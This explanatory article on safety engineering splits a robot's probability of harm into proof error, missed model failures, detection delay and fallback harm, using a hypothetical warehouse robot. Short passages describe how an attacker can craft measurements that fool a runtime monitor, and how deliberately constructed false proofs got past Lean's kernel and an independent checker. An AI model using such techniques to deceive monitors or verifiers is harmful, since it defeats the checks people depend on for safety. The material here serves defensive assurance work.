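# Splitting the probability of harm into proof error, missed model failures and detection delay

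## Why a safety proof needs a monitor for its own assumptions

A safety proof is a mathematical argument that a machine will not cause some stated harm, or will cause it with at most some stated probability. Engineers prove safety within a mathematical description of the machine and its surroundings, called the world model, so the proof applies to the real machine only while the machine and its surroundings behave as the model describes. A runtime monitor checks this during operation and raises an alarm when the behaviour no longer fits the model, so that a simpler and safer response, such as braking, can take over. Together, the proof and the monitor give an upper limit on the probability of harm, which has three parts: the error that the proof allows, the probability that the world model fails without an alarm, and the probability of harm before an alarm takes effect.

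### What the proof covers

A hypothetical warehouse robot carries goods along aisles where people also walk. Each time its software sends a command to the wheels, it predicts where the robot will be a moment later. The sensors then measure the actual position, and the difference is the prediction error. This error is never exactly zero, because wheels slip a little and sensors are noisy, so the engineers model it as random noise with a known spread. They use this world model to prove that the robot injures someone with probability at most ε = 0.0001 per mission, or on average no more than once in ten thousand missions. Each mission has a fixed length T, called the horizon, and the bound covers only harm within the horizon.

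The proof is model-conditional, meaning it shows that the probability of harm is at most 0.0001 if the prediction errors follow the modelled noise. The figure should not be quoted as the robot's accident rate, because it holds only under that condition. Suppose a forklift leaks oil in one of the aisles and the robot's braking distance doubles. The prediction errors stop following the modelled noise, and the proof no longer gives any bound on the probability of harm. The robot may be about to hit somebody, or the aisle may be empty, and the theorem is true in both cases.

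*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on safety mechanisms for aircraft and other machines, explains that real systems usually deviate from their models, and that a large enough deviation invalidates the guarantee. One remedy it describes is to include a range of possible disturbances in the model. This helps, but the range must have limits, because a proof that allowed for every conceivable floor would probably let the robot move only very slowly.

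Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues describe a real machine with the same problem in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. It is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline along the ocean floor and steers around obstacles. The researchers modelled the vehicle and its environment mathematically, and used a verification tool to check that no behaviour possible in the model breaks the mission's requirements. They had to assume that the vehicle responds to each command within a certain error of the model's prediction, which is nearly the same as the warehouse robot's assumption. They also had to assume that a neural network reads the pipeline's distance and direction from the sonar within a certain error, because the network was too complex to include in the model. A strong current can break the first assumption, and particles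 in the water can break the second. Ruchkin and colleagues call such violations likely.

Ruchkin and colleagues also point out that the guarantee holds as long as every assumption holds, so the probability that the assumptions hold is a lower bound on the probability that the mission is safe. Allowing for the proof's own error, ε, the probability of harm is therefore at most ε plus the probability that some assumption fails. This bound is correct but crude, because it counts every broken assumption as an accident, when often a broken assumption does no harm. For instance, the underwater vehicle's proof assumes that the detector never overlooks an obstacle, but this assumption doesn't matter while the detector is already reporting one. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore propose to work out in advance which assumptions matter in which situation, and to monitor each of them separately. Their position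 paper offers a way of reasoning but no measured performance, since the monitors have not yet been built.

### Rushby's case for monitoring assumptions

The idea of monitoring a proof's assumptions at run time is older than the current interest in learned controllers. *Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) discusses certified software, especially in airliners, where a regulator has to judge the risk acceptable before anyone flies. Rushby started from the observation that certification had become good enough that accidents seldom happened under the conditions designers had anticipated. He therefore expected the "primary source of software failure" to be violations of the assumptions under which engineers had built and certified the software. Some violations would come from oversights, some from circumstances nobody foresaw, and others from what he calls software aging, in which the program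 stays the same while the world around it changes.

Rushby bases this claim on experience and a few airline incidents, and gives no count of failures by cause. The claim is easier to accept when read as being about the proportion of failures. As engineers get better at making software correct within its assumptions, a larger fraction of the remaining failures must come from outside those assumptions, even if such failures stay rare.

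His proposal was to write the case for safety as a theorem with the assumptions on display:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

Here S is the system's design, the A's are the assumptions, R is the safety requirement, and ⊢ means that R follows from everything to its left. For the warehouse robot, one assumption is that prediction errors follow the modelled noise. Once an assumption is stated explicitly, engineers can ask what evidence supports it, what could make it false, and what would happen then. Most important here, they can also have software check it while the machine runs.

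Some assumptions are hard to check directly. In August 2005 a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, repeatedly departed wildly from normal flight because the unit that supplies the autopilot with air and motion data had restarted with two faulty accelerometers. The restart procedure assumed that at most one was faulty. Rushby concludes that nobody could have monitored that assumption directly, because detecting a faulty accelerometer is not always feasible. He suggests instead recording how the software behaves in testing and raising an alarm when its behaviour departs from that record. He warns that if engineers compute the record from the program itself, the record will include any faulty assumption in the program, and the monitor will pass the behaviour it should catch.

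The warehouse robot is in the same position. It has no sensor for oil on the floor. It does have its prediction errors, and on an oily floor they grow. So the monitor works from a symptom, and the price is time, because one large error could be ordinary noise and it takes a run of them before the evidence is any good. (Sequential tests, the statistical methods for weighing such a run as it comes in, determine how long that takes.)

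### Alarms, fallbacks and four outcomes

Model failure is the moment ν from which the real system no longer satisfies the proof's assumptions. The monitor raises an alarm at time τ, and a simpler behaviour, called the fallback, takes over. The robot's fallback is to brake to a halt. Braking takes time, so the fallback is effective only after a reaction time d from the alarm. When an alarm follows a model failure, the detection delay is τ − ν, and the robot is exposed from ν until τ + d.

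| | No alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The model holds | Correct silence | False alarm |
| The model has failed | Miss | Timely alarm, or late alarm if harm comes before the fallback is effective |

Hobbs and colleagues print a similar table for collision avoidance, but theirs is about whether a collision is imminent, not whether the model has failed. The model can fail without a collision being imminent, as when the oil is on the floor but nobody is near. The robot can also hit somebody while every assumption holds, because ε is small but not zero.

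Usually the monitor is correctly silent, and the proof covers that case. A false alarm stops the robot unnecessarily, and the response to it can be more dangerous than the supposed fault, as it was on American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997. The display system treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible and reset, blanking the instrument displays in mid-air. The roll rate was real, and the pilots were trying to recover from a major upset. According to Rushby, losing all their instruments at that point jeopardized the recovery.

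An F-16 flight over Arizona in May 2016 illustrates a timely alarm, although the system involved checks for an approaching collision with the ground, not for model failure. A student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and Hobbs and colleagues put the recovery at less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

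If the monitor misses a failure, nothing intervenes. Rushby describes an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in February 2005 with plenty of fuel in its other tanks. Two computers managed the movement of fuel between tanks, and the one rated healthier had control. A fault kept that computer from sending anything over the data bus, so its correct commands never reached the pumps. The backup stayed idle because, by the computers' own indications, at least one of them was still working. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

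An alarm can correctly detect a problem but come too late to prevent harm. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other machines that act in the physical world, describes anomaly detection as ineffective if the response comes after safe intervention is no longer feasible. It recommends that engineers attach a required response and a deadline to every condition they monitor.

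### The Simplex arrangement

Most designs that pair a monitor with a fallback descend from the Simplex architecture, which Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, sums up as using simplicity to control complexity. A complex controller that nobody has been able to verify does the everyday work, while a simple, verified controller stands by. A switch, also verified, hands control to the simple controller when the complex one is about to take the machine out of its recoverable states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines these as the states from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe from then on, allowing for the machine's inertia. A common rule is to shrink this set by a margin, based on how fast the state can change and how long one time step lasts, and switch controllers as soon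 as the machine leaves the smaller set. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should stay within the limits that an older, simpler one, based on the 747's control laws, can handle. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, want AI components treated the same way, as untrusted black boxes that are checked or guarded from outside while they run.

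All this protects against a bad controller but does much less against a bad world model, because the engineers use a model to work out which states are recoverable. If the warehouse robot enters the oily aisle under a Simplex switch, the switch will brake at the distance that suffices on a dry floor, and the robot will slide too far. Ruchkin and colleagues make the same criticism of advanced safety monitors in general, which rely on the models of motion and perception that are in doubt. The 777 near Perth was the type of aircraft that Sha holds up as an example, but its problem was faulty measurements, which a second set of control laws does not fix by itself.

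So a monitor for the model needs its own test of whether the observations still look like the ones the proof assumed. It can reuse the switch and the fallback from the Simplex arrangement, but the fallback now takes over when the world model has failed, so its safety must not depend on the assumption that failed. Braking, for example, is a good fallback for a robot with a faulty position sensor, but a doubtful one for a robot on oil unless it has already slowed down.

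### The bound in words

Given a fallback that is safe once it is effective, harm can happen in only three ways. It can happen while the model still holds, and the proof limits that to ε. It can follow a model failure that never raises an alarm. Or it can follow a model failure that does raise one, in the interval before the fallback is effective. Adding up the chances gives the bound:

P(harm) ≤ ε + P(the model fails and no alarm comes before the mission ends) + P(harm comes after the model fails and before the fallback that an alarm triggers is effective)

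The exact derivation requires more care about the fallback and about what "the model holds" means partway through a mission, but the idea is the same. It improves on the crude version, which added the whole probability of model failure to ε, by leaving out the failures that the monitor catches in time.

For the warehouse robot, ε is 0.0001, a figure that comes with the proof, and the engineers can time the reaction d on a test floor. The other quantities are harder to estimate because they depend on how often the world departs from the model, and in what way, and the model doesn't contain that information. A sudden spill and a slowly wearing tyre are both model failures, but a monitor that catches the spill within moments might miss the tyre wear for most of a mission.

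Making the monitor more sensitive tends to reduce both the miss term and the delay term, because the monitor misses fewer failures and catches the rest sooner. But the bound doesn't account for false alarms. A monitor that halted the robot at the start of every mission would score very well, even though the warehouse would move no goods. False alarms can also make the system less safe. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up, a pull-up with no ground to avoid, would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. With the monitor off, every model failure is a miss. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the F-16 developers put their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere", "prevent collisions", and that this order proved critical to getting the system accepted.

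## Deriving the bound

The derivation starts with a proof and no monitor, because that case shows how much a monitor could contribute. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) studied how far one can rely on a safety claim that might be false. They considered software that must act when called upon, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Each call is a demand, and the claim is that the software fails on at most a fraction y of demands. An expert believes the claim with confidence 1 − x, so x is the expert's doubt.

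If the claim is true, the probability that the software fails on a randomly chosen demand is at most y. If the claim is false, the expert has given no information about how bad the software is, so the only safe assumption is that it fails every time. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

P(failure) ≤ (1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

This formula needs only one claim and one level of confidence, and it applies to a single demand. Since x and y play identical roles, the larger one dominates the result, and in practice that is usually the doubt. Bishop and colleagues had met the informal argument that 99% confidence in a failure probability below 0.00001 is good enough to treat 0.001 as certain. By their formula, someone with that confidence can only be sure of about 0.01, ten times higher. To be sure of 0.001 from a claim of 0.0001, the expert would need 99.91% confidence.

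A similar argument arose in the early 1990s over Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its protection software was required to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but the experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. The regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000, partly because the station also had a simpler hardware system for which engineers could make a stronger claim. Bishop and colleagues point out that it was never clear how confident the assessors were in either number.

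For the warehouse robot, a mission takes the place of a demand, y is the proof's error ε = 0.0001, and x is the probability that the world model fails during the mission. If x is 0.01, the bound is 0.010099. A perfect proof, with ε = 0, would lower the bound by about one per cent, to 0.01, while halving x would nearly halve it.

A record of successful operation can reduce the doubt quickly. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, an expert has 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.0005. Before any testing, the expert can only bound the chance of failure on the next demand at 0.0105, but after 50 demands without a failure the bound falls to 0.00057. It drops steeply because a single success rules out the worst case, software that always fails. A clean record reduces the doubt less for the robot. The expert's claim is either true for all demands or false for all of them,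 whereas oil can spill in any mission. If the model fails in one mission out of a hundred, the robot will complete 50 missions without an injury more often than not, so 50 clean missions are weak evidence that the problem doesn't exist.

This difference grows over many missions, and Bishop and colleagues warn against simply compounding their bound over a system's lifetime. For 100 missions, if the 1% doubt is about whether the world model was right in the first place, the worst-case probability of at least one injury is about 2%, because the doubt counts only once. If the model instead has a new 1% chance of failing in each mission, the worst case is about 64%. The second reading applies to the robot, and p is the probability that the model fails in a given mission.

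### The robot without a monitor

The example needs a few more numbers, all hypothetical. A step is one command to the wheels followed by one measurement of the robot's position.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| T | Length of a mission | 10,000 steps |
| ε | Error that the proof allows | 0.0001 per mission |
| p | Probability that the model fails during a mission | 0.01 |
| h | Chance of harm per step after model failure, until the fallback is effective | 0.001 |
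| d | Reaction time from alarm to effective fallback | 5 steps |
| r | Chance of harm each time the fallback takes over | 0.001 |

If the model fails, every step of the mission is equally likely to be the moment when it does. Without a monitor, the robot then carries on to the end, with a 0.001 chance of injuring someone at each step. The probability that it gets through k such steps without an injury is 0.999 to the power k. A failure with 9,000 steps to go therefore almost always ends in an injury, while a failure with 500 steps to go does so about 39% of the time. Averaged over all the possible moments, the proportion of model failures that lead to harm is

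1 − (1 − 0.999^10,000) / (10,000 × 0.001) ≈ 0.90

The total is then ε + p × 0.90 = 0.0001 + 0.0090 = 0.0091, or about one mission in 110. This is slightly below the 0.0101 from Bishop and colleagues' formula, because a failure near the end of a mission may do no harm. It is still 91 times the 0.0001 that comes with the proof, and nearly 99% of it comes from model failure.

### Four kinds of harm

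In Bishop and colleagues' formula, the doubt is a fixed belief, but a monitor can update it during operation. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) built monitors that estimate the probability that each assumption of a proof holds, and combined these estimates into an overall confidence. In two case studies, the combined monitors were better calibrated than the separate ones (their probabilities matched the actual frequencies more closely), and they predicted safety violations.

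Such an estimate can prevent injuries only if something acts on it. When a fallback acts on it, the result depends on the order of four times: the model failure ν, the alarm τ, the time τ + d at which the fallback takes effect, and the time of harm σ. If one of these events never happens, its time counts as later than every step of the mission.

Any harm within the horizon (σ ≤ T) is one of four types. If the fallback was already effective, it is fallback harm, whether or not the model had failed. If the fallback wasn't effective and the model still held, it is proof harm. If the model had failed and the fallback wasn't yet effective, it is miss harm if there is no alarm by the end of the mission, and delay harm if there is one.

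| | When harm comes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proof harm | σ < ν and σ < τ + d | An unusually large but modelled error carries the robot into someone |
| Miss harm | σ ≥ ν and τ > T | The robot slides on oil, and the monitor never raises an alarm |
| Delay harm | σ ≥ ν, τ ≤ T and σ < τ + d | The monitor raises an alarm, but the robot hits someone before it can stop |
| Fallback harm | σ ≥ τ + d | The robot has stopped in an aisle, and someone trips over it |

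The four events don't overlap, and together they include every case of harm within the horizon, so their probabilities add up exactly:

P(harm) = P(proof harm) + P(miss harm) + P(delay harm) + P(fallback harm)

To see why the proof limits the probability of proof harm, imagine the same mission with the monitor disconnected and the model holding to the end. The real mission and the imagined one are identical until the model fails or the fallback becomes effective, whichever happens first. Every case of proof harm is therefore also a case of harm in the imagined mission, and by the proof this has probability at most ε. Replacing P(proof harm) with ε turns the equation into an upper bound:

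P(harm) ≤ ε + P(miss harm) + P(delay harm) + P(fallback harm)

The comparison with the imagined mission requires two conditions. First, the moment of model failure may depend on what has happened so far but not on future noise, because otherwise the steps before the failure wouldn't follow the modelled noise. Second, the everyday controller must keep running during the reaction time, or the proof must also cover the handover. For the robot, this means treating the five braking steps as normal driving.

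### What the three-term bound leaves out

The bound stated in words had three terms because it assumed that the fallback is safe once effective. This sets the probability of fallback harm to zero, which is too optimistic for most fallbacks.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) gives an example from mobile phone networks. It studies a Simplex design in which the everyday controller is a learned program, and simulates an attack in which the attacker's devices place extra load on one cell of the network. The load was real and the devices reported it accurately, so the monitor had correct information throughout and switched to the fallback correctly. The network stayed within safe limits with up to 2 additional sessions per period. With 5, it did not, because the fallback could not control so much load, and a better monitor would not have changed that.

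For the warehouse robot, the probability of fallback harm is at most r times the probability that the fallback takes over during a mission. True alarms contribute at most 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, because the model fails in only one mission in a hundred. False alarms can contribute more, because they can happen in any mission. If one mission in ten has a false alarm, they contribute at most 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, as much as the entire proof error.

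So the four-term bound accounts for false alarms only through the injuries they cause. The monitor that halts every mission at the start would still score well, with a probability of harm of about 0.001, against 0.0091 without a monitor. Using a single value of r is also a simplification, because the robot brakes on an ordinary floor after a false alarm but may have to brake on the oil after a true one, which is probably more dangerous.

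### Misses and late alarms are one quantity

Miss harm and delay harm together cover all harm between the model's failure and the point when the fallback takes effect. They differ only in whether the alarm comes before the horizon. Suppose the monitor takes 300 steps to respond to a worn tyre. If the tyre wears out at step 5,000, the alarm comes at step 5,300, and an injury in between is delay harm. If it wears out at step 9,800, the mission ends before the alarm, and an injury is miss harm. The monitor performs equally well in both cases. A longer mission would turn some misses into late alarms without making anyone safer, so a miss rate means little without the mission length.

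One could also define a miss as a model failure that the monitor has not detected by the time harm occurs. That definition needs a different delay term, because the one above already includes injuries that happen before a late alarm. Suppose the alarm always comes exactly 100 steps after the model fails. The probability that the model fails and the robot injures someone is about 0.00095 before the alarm and about 0.0010 before the fallback takes effect, five steps later. Adding the two gives 0.00195, almost twice the correct figure, because nearly all of the injuries are counted twice. With this definition of a miss, the delay term should cover only the five steps between the alarm and the effective fallback, which add about 0.00005.

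Collisions cause a similar ambiguity. The injury can be counted as delay harm, by treating the impact as setting off the alarm, or as miss harm, by treating the impact as ending the mission before any alarm. Either convention is acceptable because the total is the same, but the miss rates of two monitors are comparable only if both were calculated with the same convention.

### Joint and conditional probabilities

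Each term of the bound is a joint probability, the probability that several events all happen in the same mission. For miss harm, the model must fail, the monitor must raise no alarm, and somebody must get hurt. Figures for monitors are often conditional probabilities instead. For example, *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), a paper on predictive control with a built-in fallback, bounds the probability of missing a fault given that there is one.

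Suppose tests show that the robot's monitor misses 5% of model failures. The model fails in one mission in a hundred, so the probability that it fails and the monitor misses it is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. This is the figure to add to the bound, rather than 0.05. The bound's ε is already a fraction of missions, but the 5% is a fraction of model failures and r is a fraction of the occasions when the fallback takes over, so both have to be converted to fractions of missions before they are added to ε.

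Adding a conditional probability directly is safe, but it makes the bound too high. Multiplying p by the miss rate is exact only if the miss rate applies to the failures that happen in the warehouse. If the engineers tested the monitor on large oil spills and most of the real failures are worn tyres, the true miss rate could be much higher than 5%, and the product would be too low.

*Formalizing Probabilistic Safety Claims*, by Herencia-Zapana, Hagen and Narkawicz, shows how to do the conversion in general. Its example is a program that warns pilots when two aircraft are on course to pass too close. The program relies on satellite positioning, which has errors, and on messages that each aircraft broadcasts once a second, some of which get lost. The calculation starts with the probability that a certain number of messages have been lost. It multiplies this by the probability of a positioning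 error given those losses, and then by the probability of a particular output given both. The hazards don't have to be independent, but one has to know how each quantity depends on the ones before it.

The same chain for the robot's miss harm is:

P(miss harm) = P(model fails) × P(no alarm, given failure) × P(harm, given failure and no alarm)

With no monitor, this is 0.01 × 1 × 0.90 = 0.0090, the same figure as before. The bound stated in words left out the last factor and counted every missed failure as harm, even one two steps before the end of the mission. Leaving it out is valid in an upper bound because adding a condition to a joint event can never make it more probable, as Herencia-Zapana and colleagues also show. For the robot without a monitor, the omission raises the term from 0.0090 to 0.01. Where model failures seldom hurt anyone, it would overstate the danger much more.

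### Why the average delay is not enough

Two monitors with the same average detection delay can allow different amounts of harm during that delay. Suppose the oil lies 50 steps before a crossing where people walk, and the robot will hit someone at the crossing unless it has stopped. The fallback needs 5 steps to stop the robot, so the alarm must come within 45 steps of the model failure. A monitor that always takes 20 steps to raise the alarm prevents every such accident. Another monitor takes 1 step in nine cases out of ten and 191 steps in the tenth. Its average delay is also 20 steps, but it lets an accident happen in 10% of model failures.

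We can conclude very little from an average delay of 20 steps alone. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can be far above its average, gives an upper bound of 20/46, or about 43%, on the probability of a delay of 46 steps or more. A useful guarantee would limit the probability that the alarm comes too late, and the longest acceptable delay depends on the crossing.

The running example is simpler because the chance of harm is the same at every step and doesn't depend on how long the monitor takes. The probability of harm between the model failure and an effective fallback is therefore at most h times the average number of exposed steps. With an average delay of 20 steps, this is 0.001 × (20 + 5) = 0.025 per model failure, or 0.00025 per mission. In a real warehouse, harm is more likely at busy crossings than in quiet aisles, so the engineers would need either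 the full distribution of delays or a value of h high enough for the most dangerous places.

A monitor can also have a low average delay because it misses the difficult failures. If the monitor that takes 191 steps in one case out of ten raised no alarm in those cases, its average delay would fall from 20 steps to 1, because the average includes only the alarms it raises. The robot would injure just as many people at the crossing, but those injuries would now count as miss harm.

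### A published bound with similar ingredients

Sylvester Kaczmarek, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, published a related bound in the journal *Neurocomputing* in 2026. According to Al-Eryani, it treats the monitor as an imperfect sensor with measured false-negative and false-positive rates and a measured distribution of detection latency, and it puts an upper limit on the risk of failure over a finite horizon. Al-Eryani considers it the strongest existing guarantee for an imperfect monitor.

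These ingredients fit the four events well. The false-negative rate affects miss harm, and the latency distribution affects delay harm. Using the whole distribution avoids the problem with averages. The false-positive rate affects fallback harm because it influences how often the fallback takes over unnecessarily. But these measures describe only the monitor. Finding the probability that the warehouse robot injures someone also requires p and h, which depend on the warehouse, and r, which depends on the fallback.

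A measured latency may cover only part of the detection delay. *Verifiable Control and Calibrated Trust in Embodied Neuromorphic Agents for Safety-Critical Applications*, a workshop paper by Kaczmarek on a robot for use near the Moon, describes a safety supervisor that checks limits on speed, motor current and other quantities. Its checking and switching logic takes a median of 0.35 milliseconds of computing time per control cycle, and 0.48 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. The detection delay in the bound starts when the model fails, so it also includes any time before a measured quantity crosses its limit. On the oily floor, a supervisor like this could finish every check in under a millisecond and still take hundreds of steps to raise an alarm.

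Al-Eryani objects that a bound based on measured rates only works if the monitor's errors are random. An attacker who controls enough of the measurements can choose them to deceive the monitor. Al-Eryani shows how to construct two courses of events, one safe and one unsafe, that produce the same measurements, so no monitor can use them to distinguish the two. Every injury would still belong to one of the four events, but the engineers could not use a miss rate from tests with random faults to bound the misses that such an attacker could cause.

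## The proof term: harm while the model holds

The bound caps the probability of harm before model failure at ε, which is 0.0001 per mission for the warehouse robot. A single mathematical proof seldom accounts for all of ε. Part of it is a probability calculated inside the world model, and the rest allows for errors in that calculation that could occur even while the model holds.

### A barrier certificate for the robot

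Suppose the robot follows a line painted along an aisle, and people keep out of a lane that extends 8 centimetres to each side of the line. Let x be the robot's sideways position relative to the line. Each command halves x, and then the floor and the wheels add noise w, so the next position is 0.5x + w. The monitor measures w as the prediction error. In the model, w follows a normal distribution with mean zero, and x is measured in standard deviations of w. If one standard deviation is a centimetre, the robot becomes unsafe when x reaches 8 or −8.

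A barrier certificate is a function B that gives every state a number, somewhat like a danger score. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2025) gives the standard conditions. B is never negative, it is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and from any safe state its average value after the next step is no higher than its value now. If such a function exists, the probability that the machine stays safe is at least 1 − B(x₀), where x₀ is the starting state.

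The proof treats the robot as frozen from the moment it becomes unsafe. B does not rise on average, so its average value at the end of the mission is at most B(x₀). At that point B is at least 1 in the missions that became unsafe and at least 0 in the others, so its average is also at least the probability of becoming unsafe. That probability is therefore at most B(x₀).

For the robot, B can't satisfy the last condition exactly. When the robot is on the line, any noise moves it away, so a score that grows with distance must rise. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) lets B rise by up to c per step on average, which weakens the bound to B(x₀) + cT. Nearly the same proof works with the score B(x) + c × (steps remaining), which doesn't rise on average.

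One function that works is B(x) = exp(0.3x² − 19.2), which equals 1 at the edges of the lane. Averaged over the noise, it rises by at most 0.0000000027 per step, with the largest rise on the line. Over 10,000 steps this adds up to at most 0.000027, and the starting value is negligible. So if the model holds, the robot leaves its lane with probability at most 0.000027 per mission.

The simpler choice B(x) = x²/64 also equals 1 at the edges, but it can rise by 1/64 per step, so the bound for the same robot becomes 156, which is useless for a probability. Even the better certificate is pessimistic, since adding up the chances of being outside the lane at each step gives less than 0.0000001.

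Oumer and colleagues show the same effect in a system that also halves its state at each step. A computer search over polynomials of degree three could prove only a 0.6% probability of safety. Degree six gave 10.8%, and degree ten gave 38.9%. Yet the first step would need noise about nine standard deviations from its mean to land in the unsafe range, so the low figures reflect the polynomials much more than the danger. (For certificates that are too costly to verify everywhere, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, have a monitor check the conditions during operation, over the region the machine could reach next.)

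### Confidence, when the noise comes from data

The calculation above assumed normal noise. Engineers who don't want to assume this can estimate the noise from samples, but then the samples might be unrepresentative by bad luck. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, include this possibility in the guarantee. Their procedure looks for a certificate that satisfies its conditions for every sampled disturbance. With confidence at least 1 − δ over the draw of the samples, any certificate it accepts keeps the system safe at each step with probability at least 1 − a, where a is the permitted error per step, and over k steps with probability at least (1 − a)^k. The number of samples must be at least

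(2/a) × (ln(1/δ) + m)

where m is the number of adjustable coefficients in the certificate.

These requirements are hard to meet for a long mission. To keep the total over 10,000 steps below 0.0001, the robot needs a = 0.00000001. With ten coefficients and δ = 0.00001, the formula requires about 4.3 billion independent samples, or 430,000 missions' worth of steps. All of them must come from the conditions in which the robot will work, because samples from a dry floor provide no information about oil.

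As in Bishop and colleagues' formula, ε has to include the doubt δ, because a certificate based on unlucky samples might give no protection. Reducing δ takes few extra samples, since the number required depends on δ only through a logarithm, but reducing *a* by a factor of ten takes ten times as many samples.

### Errors in the prover, the specification and the code

Computers usually check long proofs, and the checking software can have bugs. Lean, a widely used proof checker, runs every proof through a small core program called the kernel. In July 2026 its developers fixed two kernel bugs, each of which allowed a malicious program to get any statement accepted as a theorem. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the other came to light after Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted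 "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The disproof relied on the bug.

An honest proof about a robot is unlikely to trigger such a bug. Checking the proof with a second, independent program also helps. According to Lean's release notes, the external checker nanoda didn't have the Collatz bug, but Kumar showed how one false proof could exploit that bug together with a different one in nanoda. The risk is therefore greater when whoever writes the proof is trying hard to get it accepted. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that a later Lean release fixed three more soundness bugs, all found by AI adversarial testing.

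A correct proof may also establish the wrong thing. The robot's certificate shows that it stays in its lane, which prevents injuries only if people stay out of the lane. If a child runs across, the robot can injure the child while x is zero and every prediction error is ordinary. A program verified in Lean had a similar gap. It contained two bugs outside what the proofs covered, according to a comment in a discussion that bumbledraven (2026) started about *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*. One was a missing specification, and the other was in the C++ software that Lean programs need to run.

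Finally, the proof is usually about idealised mathematics, but the machine runs code. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified program that certifies image classifiers. A certificate means that changing an image by less than a given amount does not alter its classification. The verified program assumes exact arithmetic, whereas real classifiers round their results. For three normally trained classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for changes far too small to matter. Murray then altered the weights of a classifier for handwritten digits to amplify its rounding errors by a factor of about a million. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For at least 24 of those, a change within the certified limit altered the classification.

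Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic used to run them, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. Such attacks require someone to tamper with the network. For the warehouse robot, ordinary rounding error is tiny compared with a centimetre of noise, though strictly the certificate covers rounding error only if the engineers allow for it. The theory behind Murray's solution is machine-checked, but the certifier Murray ran is an unverified Python program.

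The monitor can't detect a flawed proof or a missing specification, because the robot still behaves exactly as modelled, so those errors belong in ε. If a coding error changes the prediction errors, the engineers could instead treat it as a model failure at the first step, which the monitor might detect. Either treatment is valid provided that they count the error only once.

Adding the parts gives

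ε = probability proved in the model + δ + probability of a serious error in the prover, specification or code

Allowing 0.000027 for the certificate and 0.00001 for δ leaves 0.000063 for the last part, or about one faulty proof in 16,000. It would be hard to find records of enough comparable proofs to support that figure, so it is mostly judgement. The running example keeps ε = 0.0001, but the engineers would be wise to publish the three numbers separately. δ and the last part are also doubts about a single proof that every mission shares, so they don't accumulate over many missions the way fresh noise does.

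### Why ε still holds when the model fails later

The derivation of the bound compared the real mission with an imagined one in which the model holds to the end. A coupling makes that comparison precise by building two random processes together so that we can compare them event by event.

The twin is a hypothetical mission constructed from the real one. While the model holds and the fallback isn't yet effective, the twin copies every movement and prediction error of the real robot. Once the model fails or the fallback becomes effective, the twin stops copying and continues to the horizon under the everyday controller, with new errors drawn from the modelled noise.

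Every step of the twin then follows the model, given the steps before it. The copied steps follow it because the model still held, and the later steps follow it by construction. The proof therefore applies to the twin. Any harm to the real mission during the copying also happens to the twin, so proof harm has probability at most ε, however likely the model is to fail.

The twin also shows why the moment of model failure must not depend on future noise. If the twin stopped copying whenever a large error was about to happen, it would copy the small errors and redraw the large ones, so large errors would be rarer in its noise than in the model's.

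### Harm given that no alarm has sounded

Even if the model never fails, the probability of harm in a mission where the monitor stays silent can exceed ε. Suppose ε is 0.0001, 10,000 missions include one injury, and an oversensitive monitor halts 9,000 missions that would have been harmless. The injury then occurs in one of the 1,000 silent missions, so the probability of harm given silence is 0.001, ten times ε.

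If the model holds throughout, the probability of harm given no alarm is at most ε divided by the probability of no alarm. If one mission in ten has a false alarm, this is 0.00011, so for a reasonable monitor the correction is small over a whole mission, but it can be large at a particular moment. If ordinary noise has carried the robot to x = 7, the certificate only limits the chance of leaving the lane from there to about B(7) = 0.011, whether or not the monitor has raised an alarm. The terms of the bound are joint probabilities, so they avoid this problem.

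### Small errors in the model

No real noise is exactly normal, so the assumption that prediction errors follow the modelled noise is strictly false from the first step of every mission. The proof is therefore useful only if a small error in the model causes only a small error in the result.

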